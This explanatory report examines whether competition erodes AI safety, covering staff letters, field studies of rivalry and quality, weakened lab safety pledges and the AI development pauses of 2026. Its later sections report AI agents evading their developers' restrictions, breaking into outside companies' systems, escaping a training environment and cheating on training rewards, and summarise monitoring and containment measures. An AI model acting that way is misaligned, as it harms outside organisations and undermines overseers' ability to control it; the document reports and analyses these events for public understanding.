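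The numbers also look smaller beside the size of the companies. A count that thezvi reproduces, using staff totals from LinkedIn, puts the signers at 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff. In 2023, 97 per cent of OpenAI's employees had signed to get Altman back. (OpenAI was then less than a tenth of its present size, and near-unanimity is easier among 770 people than among 10,000.)

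The signers of the 2026 letter work for competing companies, which could matter a great deal. In the earlier example of five teams with a hundred researchers each, if 60 people leave one team and can't be replaced, the first success is delayed by about 100 days. If 60 people leave each of the five teams, the delay is three years. Staff who act across the whole industry also take away their employers' best argument, that a rival would use the time to get ahead. This only works if the walkout covers every serious competitor, and nobody from xAI, Elon Musk's company, was prominent among the signers. There is also no sign that the signers would go as far as a strike.

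Coxon nevertheless thinks the companies worry about staff leaving. In November he said that they "only give lip service to slowing down" to prevent a mass exodus, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. This is his interpretation of his former employers' motives. If he is right, staff already have enough power to change what the companies say, but not yet what they do.

### The case for staying

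In the same conversation, Coxon said he wasn't sure he had been right to leave, and that he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research. He did not rule out going back.

There is a good case for staying. If a company will build the technology anyway, how dangerous it is may depend on how careful its builders are. An insider can test models, object to a release and see problems that outsiders never hear about. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, points out that the members who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, and then nobody is left inside to complain. One safety researcher among a few dozen may also affect a project's safety far more than one engineer among thousands affects its speed.

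Anthropic applies the same reasoning to itself as a company. It once commented that "you can't do safety from second place", a remark that thezvi includes in a list of criticisms of Anthropic in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. For a company, the argument for influence becomes an argument for being in front, and it's hard to say what would ever count against that argument.

In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams described an individual facing this question. George, a chemist who needs work, opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research more enthusiastically. If only results matter, it seems George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning didn't give proper weight to the fact that George himself would be developing the weapons, against his own convictions.

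Another objection also concerns results. A laboratory can fill up with people like George, who each join to keep out somebody worse or stay to be a moderating influence, and who together supply the skill that the project needs. The enthusiasts they displaced may be hard at work for a competitor. If 60 people in a team of a hundred wish that nobody would build the technology, every one of them can be right that leaving on their own would change nothing, and the project still goes ahead with mostly reluctant staff. This is a stag hunt inside the company. A pledge to leave that takes effect only when enough colleagues have signed would let them find out how many they are, without anyone having to go first.

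How much influence insiders really have is difficult to check, because the successes are mostly private. A company can't easily publish the dangerous things that it was talked out of doing. People also have reasons to overrate their influence when the job is interesting and pays extremely well. Coxon had to give up his Anthropic shares before they vested, and he was at first unwilling to part with his OpenAI shares, which he himself called "blood money". (He promised a few days later to give their value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).)

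Someone who stays to influence a project could at least decide beforehand what would make them leave, and tell a few people. Rotblat was willing to work at Los Alamos only while Germany might be building a bomb, and he left when he learned that it wasn't. Without such a condition, other people can't distinguish staying to influence a project from simply working on it, and after a few years the person who stayed may not feel much difference either.

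## Do firms give up safety when rivals press them?

The race models assume that care slows developers down, and that competitors will give up some care to gain speed. Outside AI, economists have tested this in a few fields where they could count the competitors and rate the quality of their work.

### Protein structures

A protein's function depends on its three-dimensional shape, and the first laboratory to work out the shape of an important protein gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied more than 20,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each one on measures of quality such as how fine a detail the experiment could resolve. They used what scientists would have known beforehand, such as how many papers already covered a protein, to predict how often others would cite its structure, and called this prediction the structure's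 potential.

Teams were 60 per cent more likely to race each other on structures ranked near the top for promise (the 90th percentile) than on those near the bottom (the 10th). Laboratories finished the more promising structures over two months sooner, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Important proteins might simply be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein adjusted for protein size, which hardly changed the result. They also looked at publicly funded consortia, which were meant to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. The consortia published papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they had little reason to fear coming second. The quality of their structures also fell as the protein's potential rose, but less steeply, and they spent slightly longer on promising proteins while other laboratories hurried. The gap between the two groups suggests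 that competition lowered quality by about 0.4 standard deviations, which Hill and Stein consider a cautious estimate.

They found no significant difference in quality between structures that had actually been in a race and those that hadn't, which fits less well with their other results. They argue that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, who may not exist, so a count of actual races is a poor measure of pressure. In a survey experiment that supports this, researchers from several fields said they would work faster and run fewer checks on a project if they believed it was very competitive. Survey answers are weaker evidence than behaviour, but the level of competition in each description was assigned at random, so the difficulty of the project can't explain the answers.

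In this field, rivalry made work faster but lowered its quality. Other teams later repaired most of the damage by solving the same structures again, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

### Car inspections

Bad car inspections mostly harm people who aren't the garage's customers. In New York State, private garages test exhaust emissions at a price set by the state, and most of them also do repairs. A driver whose car fails is less likely to come back.

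*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities. Each extra competitor within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. Only 7 per cent of cars fail, so the increase amounts to passing about one in every hundred cars that should have failed.

Nobody saw the mechanics cheat, but the pattern of results is hard to explain if they didn't. Facilities that tested only their owners' vehicles, such as a police department's, didn't become more lenient when there were more testing facilities nearby. Competition affected the results for cars built before 2001, whose test is easier to fake, but had almost no effect on those for newer cars. New garages, most of which close within two years, responded about four times as strongly to nearby competitors as established ones did.

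The effect of one more competitor is small compared with the total amount of cheating. Bennett and colleagues cite studies estimating that, under an older test, garages fraudulently passed 20 to 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. Much of that cheating would probably continue with one fewer garage nearby, because drivers want to pass and garages want their repair work.

Manufacturers have also cheated on emissions, most famously Volkswagen, whose cars could detect a laboratory test and run more cleanly during it. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that used road measurements to avoid this problem. The study found more cheating where competition was fiercer, as measured by the maker's market share and the number of similar models available to buyers.

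### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, an update of its short-haul jet with engines that burned much less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new plane. The following July, American Airlines, which had long bought only from Boeing, ordered 260 Airbus jets. In August, Boeing's board approved an updated 737 instead of a new plane.

The new 737's engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, although the plane had two. Faulty sensor readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

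The transport committee of the US House of Representatives reported in September 2020 that Boeing had been under "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the Airbus A320neo. It traced several decisions to this pressure, including efforts to cut costs and keep the 737 MAX on schedule. Airlines save money if pilots can move to a new plane without simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required that training. This gave Boeing a reason to play down MCAS, the plane's new flight-control software. In a settlement with the Justice Department in January 2021, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the aviation regulator about MCAS.

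Rivalry explains the timing of the 737 MAX and Boeing's decision to update an old design better than it explains the single sensor. Using both of the plane's sensors would have been cheap compared with the programme, and Boeing wasn't short of money, having spent more than $40 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and early 2019. Airbus faced the same competition and gave the A320 three such sensors. The House committee also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS fault and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing went on assuming that airline pilots would react within a few seconds. That was optimism, though a company in less of a hurry might have questioned it.

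The Indonesian accident investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, covering design, maintenance and the crew, but not competition. Accident investigators usually stop at the faulty part or the missing instruction, while congressional committees look for motives, so the causes they report tend to depend on which kind they look for.

### Competitors with a reason to be careful

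American airlines' accident rate kept falling after 1978, when Congress let them set their own fares and routes, even as fares fell and new airlines entered. This suggests that competition does not generally make companies careless. But a 1990 study of 35 airlines by the economist Nancy Rose found that less profitable ones had more accidents, especially among small carriers. Financial strain may therefore reduce safety somewhat even in an industry that is getting safer.

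Airlines have unusual reasons to be careful. A crash is public, kills the airline's own customers and crew, and can frighten people away from flying altogether, and regulators can ground a fleet. Since the late 1990s, American airlines, manufacturers and unions have also worked with the government in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which studies accidents and agrees on remedies. The team set out to cut the risk of dying in a crash by 80 per cent in ten years. It reported a fall of 83 per cent, though better aircraft would have produced some of that anyway.

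After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because they realised that an accident at one company could shut down everybody's reactors. INPO sends teams that include engineers from other companies to inspect each plant. It grades the plants and shares the grades with the heads of all the companies, and a poor grade raises a plant's insurance premiums. The standard account of INPO is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one a year by the early 1990s.

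Most of these companies were regional monopolies, so they could share their problems without losing customers. A better test came when several states opened their electricity markets around 2000 and owners sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to compete. In a study published in 2014, the economist Catherine Hausman found no sign that safety got worse at these plants, and some measures improved. A likely reason is that a competitive plant earns nothing while shut down, so avoiding incidents also makes money. Throughout this period, the government kept its inspectors on site and INPO kept grading the plants.

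A garage that lets a car that pollutes too much pass its emissions test pleases the driver and harms strangers, while an airline that skips maintenance puts its own business at risk. AI companies are somewhere in between, since customers notice when a product is unreliable but may never notice that it makes a weapon easier to develop.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company will test its models for severe dangers and which safeguards it requires before release. When OpenAI published the April 2025 version, it said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

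These conditions prevent OpenAI from copying its least careful competitor, but they still allow it to weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose three developers each promise to stay a little safer than the least careful company in the industry. If a fourth company drops its safeguards, the other three can drop most of theirs without breaking their promises.

Anthropic made a stronger commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, promising to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. A 2025 version of the policy added an exception: Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

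In February 2026, version 3.0 removed the general pledge. According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, Anthropic will no longer stop developing a potentially dangerous model if a competitor has already released a similar one, and it will pause only if it believes it is ahead. The company now publishes safety goals, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and grades its own progress towards them.

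Anthropic justified the change partly by saying that governments had moved towards competitiveness and growth and had been slow to act on safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." Kaplan described the change as a renewed commitment to safety, arguing that the world is no safer if one careful company stops and the others carry on.

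Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* accepts this logic and finds it alarming for that reason. In its account, the industry's firmest commitment disappeared once it became a disadvantage, without anyone having to lie or coerce Anthropic. The article notes that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the pledge and $380 billion when it dropped it, but doesn't claim that one caused the other. City AM reports that a safety researcher, Mrinank Sharma, had left earlier in the year partly because of the changes.

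Kaplan's argument depends on Anthropic's pause having no effect on anyone else. If it made a rival more willing to pause, or gave a government a reason to act, stopping alone could still be worthwhile. Even if his reasoning is right, it's unclear why Anthropic took more than two years to act on it, because the company had competitors in 2023 too. The danger thresholds were further off then, so the promise to pause demanded little of the company, but by 2026 it might have had to keep that promise.

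Anthropic's policy change shows that a company can give up a safety commitment and cite its rivals as the reason, which is more direct evidence than anything in the field studies. It doesn't show that Anthropic tested its next model less carefully, because a company can withdraw a promise and still take the precautions it covered.

### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale. American companies must warn investors in a prospectus about anything that might hurt the business, and they can be sued for leaving something out, so they tend to list every danger they can think of, though they also have good reason not to invent facts.

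The prospectus warns that Anthropic's safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals without such limits, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. This is the assumption of the race models in a legal document. Yeni Şafak also reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of the previous quarter's revenue. If a model earns most of its money for six months, until rivals bring out something better, then releasing it six weeks late loses almost a quarter of that time. (Anthropic had by then decided to delay one training run by more than a month, so the price hadn't stopped it altogether.)

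A draft of Anthropic's prospectus, which Reuters saw in September, called safety work "resource-intensive" and said its returns were unclear. The draft gave no figure for safety spending, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, but Anthropic had said elsewhere that about 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. That week may not be typical, and some safety work needs people more than computers.

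In its prospectus, Anthropic presents speed as both a source of income and a danger. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company increasingly uses its models to build their successors, and it warns that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get AI to improve itself, and that it won't slow the general pace of development on its own. This is a critic's paraphrase, but it fits the February policy.

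Some passages in Anthropic's prospectus suggest that firms also have commercial reasons to keep their systems safe. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that Anthropic expects the market to reward safe and trustworthy systems. Many of its largest customers have no long contract, so they could leave after a scandal as easily as for a better model. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the prospectus also warns that a serious accident with any company's AI could bring a public backlash and heavy regulation for all AI companies. Nuclear operators were in the same position in 1979, which led them to inspect each other through INPO. AI companies have the same motive but haven't yet built a similar body.

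Legal liability gives less protection against the largest dangers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of being sued gives it no further reason to prevent losses above that amount. An insurer that can't cover the loss also has less reason to inspect the company and charge it more for carelessness, as nuclear insurers do.

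### Comparing the developers

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models, compared with six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. People who knew about the process blamed competition. One of them, who had tested GPT-4, said testers had found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. That could be true of routine tests, but running them faster doesn't give people more time to think of dangers nobody has listed.

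Outside groups have also tried to rank the companies. In December 2025 a panel of experts convened by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Five others, including xAI, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. In July 2025 SaferAI, a French organisation that rates how companies manage risk, gave Anthropic 35 per cent, OpenAI 33 per cent, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI 22 per cent or less.

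Both rankings rely heavily on what companies publish, so a careful but secretive company would do badly. Still, they don't show that the companies closest to the front are the least careful, since Anthropic and OpenAI have been among the leaders in both the rankings and capability. In some race models the teams that are behind cut safety most, which would fit the low marks of xAI and Meta. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of concerns about safety, and xAI's founder has different priorities, so the differences may depend more on who runs the companies than on their place in the race.

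Competition may also have spread some precautions. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks during 2025. Governments had also asked for them at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and publishing a framework costs a company much less than delaying a product. Companies can easily copy a rival's policy while it doesn't constrain them, and the two leading companies have both written exceptions into their policies for when it does.

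### Competition, money and optimism

Safety can suffer without pressure from a rival. In January 1986 managers at NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol approved the launch of the space shuttle Challenger although engineers had warned that the cold might damage its seals. The presidential commission that investigated the explosion found that NASA had been straining to keep an ambitious flight schedule. NASA had set that schedule itself, partly to justify the shuttle's cost. Europe's Ariane rocket competed with the shuttle to launch some satellites, but nobody else was about to fly a shuttle. Even a monopoly can hurry because it has made promises or because it has spent so much money that it feels unable to wait.

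AI companies have made promises and spent money on a far larger scale. Anthropic has committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, whatever happens to its sales, according to Yeni Şafak. It would need to grow quickly even if it had no rivals. But it presumably wouldn't have signed such contracts so early if rivals hadn't been bidding for the same chips, so the pressure from the contracts isn't fully separate from the pressure of competition.

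Optimism would lead firms to some of the same choices as pressure from rivals. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models* reports that Anthropic tells investors that AI must become more powerful to become safer. Anyone who believes this has a reason to keep developing more powerful AI even without competitors. The belief also suits a company that sells powerful AI, and outsiders can't tell how much of it the company would still hold if doing so were unprofitable.

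The companies' own explanations also deserve some skepticism. Blaming rivals for a weakened safety promise is more flattering than saying that the promise was costing money, and it supports a request for rules that would bind those rivals. But Anthropic doesn't give way to every pressure. In the month it dropped the pause pledge, it was also refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, as Nolan reports.

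The studies of proteins and car inspections give the best evidence that competition leads to worse work, because each includes a comparison group that did similar work but faced less competition. In both, competition made the work somewhat worse but did not account for all the bad work. AI has no such comparison group, since every leading developer faces the same competitors. There is fairly strong evidence that rivalry has weakened AI companies' safety promises, because their own policies make those promises depend on what rivals do. The evidence that it has made the models more dangerous is much weaker and consists mostly of anonymous accounts of shortened tests.

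Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy could eventually provide a test. If the company has a dangerous model and a clear lead and still doesn't pause, its rivals can't be the reason. Outsiders could learn more from records the developers already have, showing when testing of each model began and ended, what it found, and when the nearest competitor announced a release. If tests got shorter only when a rival was about to launch, it would be hard to dispute that competition was the cause. If they were just as short at other times, money or optimism would be a better explanation.

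## Did the AI pauses of 2023 to 2026 hold?

No leading AI company paused in 2023, when an open letter asked all of them to stop together for six months. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their work several times, although no rival had promised to do the same. None of these pauses is known to have ended because a competitor was getting ahead. But most were short and covered only part of the companies' work, and outsiders cannot verify many of the details.

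### The letter of March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they asked governments to impose one if the laboratories wouldn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

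No laboratory announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini. Musk had founded xAI in the same month as the letter, and the company released its first model that November. Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. This could have looked like compliance, but he didn't present it as a response to the letter, which he thought lacked technical detail.

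The letter's defenders, including the institute's president, Max Tegmark, say it encouraged people to voice fears they had kept to themselves. In May the heads of the three companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In November Britain held the first international summit on AI safety. The letter may well have helped, but nobody can say how much, because ChatGPT was already alarming people and Hinton's departure from Google also got a lot of attention.

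Unlike Paul Berg's 1974 letter, this one wasn't signed by the heads of the leading laboratories, which were funded by private investors instead of a public agency. So the episode suggests that an appeal from outside can't start a pause by itself. It isn't an example of rivals breaking a pause, because the laboratories had never agreed to one.

Dario Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks what anyone would have done with the extra time, since the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits its developers' intentions and human values) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a good argument about laboratory research, but the signers of the letter wanted to use the time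 to write shared safety rules for independent experts to audit. They could have started on that without a dangerous model, and in 2026 Amodei was asking for something similar much more urgently.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

Most of the 2026 pauses followed incidents in which AI agents got past their developers' restrictions and, in several cases, broke into outside organisations' systems.

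| Company | What stopped | When | Reason given | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | August | Attack by its agents on another company | Resumed after two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | August | Safety work after the same attack | Resumed on 28 August |
| Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks in the summer | Unauthorised actions by its models in security tests | Temporary, no exact date given |
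| OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | From September | An agent escaped from its training environment | No date given in its November statement |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September | Its researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Shelved |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Autumn | Its filters against misuse weren't good enough | When the filters improve |
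| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to January | Security and alignment | Anthropic's own review in January |

The August pauses targeted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. A model can also learn to earn the reward by cheating. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both blamed their training environments for part of the trouble. OpenAI added monitoring that alerts its safety staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity and automatically halts the work if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks attempts to escape from a test and calls in a human. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

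OpenAI's September pause was wider. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Greg Brockman later said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that the engineers could work on security. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, which KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. It is harder to say how long the pause lasted. An outside commenter on a LessWrong post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, guesses that OpenAI lost about as much time as Anthropic later gave up.

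On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said it would wait longer if its safety work wasn't good enough by then. He also said that no incident had caused the delay, which sets it apart from the pauses in August and September. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to get the whole model. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continued. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

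The hold on releases is a separate measure. Johnson's (2026) *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* quotes Amodei as saying that the company had delayed some launches until it got better at detecting misuse. It had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further. Earlier in the year it had held back its Mythos model for longer, from February to June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months because of this.

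Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up about half its lead. The delay seems smaller given how fast the field is moving. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. At that speed, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would still make about 77 per cent more progress in a year than it had made the year before, and Anthropic has stopped much less than all its work.

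### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, though safety and security work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, and to let a qualified agency extend the period. The purpose is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

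The control rod, a waiting period before each new model helps to build the next, would limit how many generations of models a company could build in a year. Suppose that a company takes 120 days to build its next model, and that each new model halves the time needed for the one after it. The intervals are then 120, 60, 30 and 15 days, and so on, and their total never exceeds 240 days, however many models there are. Real companies would run short of chips long before they built an unlimited number of models, but a waiting period also sets a limit. A wait of 14 days allows at most 26 generations in a year, 60 days allows six and 90 days allows four.

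Anthropic's 14-day wait would therefore make little difference while new generations are months apart, but it would matter a lot if they began to arrive every week. The longer wait would start to matter much sooner. Neither would stop progress, because companies could keep using older models to do capability research during the wait. Companies would also have to decide which research counts as safety work, which is hard because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably often makes it more useful too.

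### What the other companies did

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, a source hostile to Amodei's proposals. Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. Google too had some reason to slow down, since it disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies during tests in May. Meta's Muse had also got into another company's systems. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. He pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security.

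Anthropic didn't wait for OpenAI either. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same month as OpenAI's wider pause and ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace.

These releases don't quite show that rivals used OpenAI's pause to get ahead. Google's mid-October model must have been in development before OpenAI paused in September, so Google was probably following an existing plan. Showing that a rival took advantage would require evidence that it brought a release forward or expanded a training run because OpenAI had stopped.

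Each company that paused in August was repairing its own systems after its own incidents, so the pauses aren't good evidence of cooperation, even though they came close together. Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, wondered on X whether the pauses were a success for the employees' July letter. He added that next time the companies should act before any "absurd loss of control events". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

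Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a company can influence its rivals without an agreement. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then nearly always became more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and the approach works best for practices that are much less of a burden than losing good staff.

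In September Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI made the same promise. No rival is known to have copied the six-week delay, though the delay was only a few days old at the start of December.

### Why Anthropic's shares rose

Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks when it announced the delay. They rose about 7 per cent when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) and closed 15.9 per cent higher, at $106.45. That rise alone isn't enough to show that investors reward restraint, or even that they don't mind it.

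But Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it was delaying a pretraining run by more than a month, so anyone who cared could have sold the stock, or declined to buy it, before the essay appeared. The index company MSCI was also adding the stock to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced funds that track those indexes to buy it.

The essay also contained good commercial news. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, partly for security, and that Claude had sped this up. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI against encryption. The company didn't confirm them and some experts thought them overblown, but a few investors may have taken them as a sign of how far ahead the company was.

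The share price was already volatile. It had dipped below the $83 offer price the week before, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* puts the company's value at $2 trillion on its first day of trading and about $1.3 trillion by the time of the essay. It would be hard to learn much from a company's share price unless the company announced an unexpected pause on an otherwise quiet day.

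### Who would enforce common rules?

In his first essay, in September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that had attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed evaluators inside every frontier company, then common limits among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, because it could not take the other two steps alone.

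The second essay is an outline for a law. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and has five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they begin to train it and when they begin to use it internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
- A government agency, or testers with a government licence, would examine the models.
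- Independent evaluators would work inside each company.
- A new model would have to wait before it helped to build its successors.
- Models above certain levels of capability would need matching levels of safety and security.

Under Amodei's proposal, regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release. A qualified agency, such as the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, would set the levels, and Amodei doesn't propose figures.

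Amodei considered a cap on computing power for AI research, but prefers blocking models that aren't safe enough because this gives companies a reason to develop better safeguards. In the race models described earlier, a developer that takes more care falls behind, but under Amodei's rule the first developer to get its safeguards ready is the first allowed to continue. This works only if the regulator can tell when a convincing report describes poor safeguards.

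OpenAI also asks for common standards in its statement of the same day, so that caution isn't punished. Altman and Brockman propose limits on how far AI may exceed people, which could rise as safety methods improve. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards to pass each threshold. For the first, it would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing. Brockman has said this is urgent because researchers now follow a model's thinking partly by reading the reasoning it writes out, and newer models may do more of their work without writing it down.

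OpenAI favors measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a one in ten chance, its perplexity is 10, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Jakub Pachocki had published OpenAI's scores the week before. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but rivals would have to test their models on the same text, and that text could not have been in any model's training data. Perplexity may also miss skills that a model gains later through reinforcement learning. OpenAI would use it only alongside other tests.

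OpenAI's statement doesn't say where the first limit would be, who would check that companies obey, or what would happen to one that didn't (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman had welcomed a federal framework in September, but according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, he also said then that companies needn't wait for one. He saw the clearest need for government help in dealing with other countries. Amodei thinks self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger everybody.

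Whether published scores and outside auditors would be enough depends on which game the companies are playing. In a stag hunt, they might be. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would read its rivals' scores and carry on, and only something like Amodei's regulator could stop it. Google and xAI have said less about what they would do, so it would be rash to assume the companies are in a stag hunt.

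### What the critics say

**Outsiders can't see the pauses.** Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic alone will decide when its safety work is good enough. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of their training, as it might have done anyway.

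Other commenters replied that a fake pause would risk a lot of trust for a small gain, and that an employee would probably expose it. Tech Trenches also accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the delay was in Anthropic's prospectus. Embedded evaluators could settle the matter. METR has already seen enough internal data to estimate Anthropic's speed, so it could presumably confirm when a training run started. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the evaluators have the same access as an employee, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets, but confirming a date shouldn't require revealing many of them.

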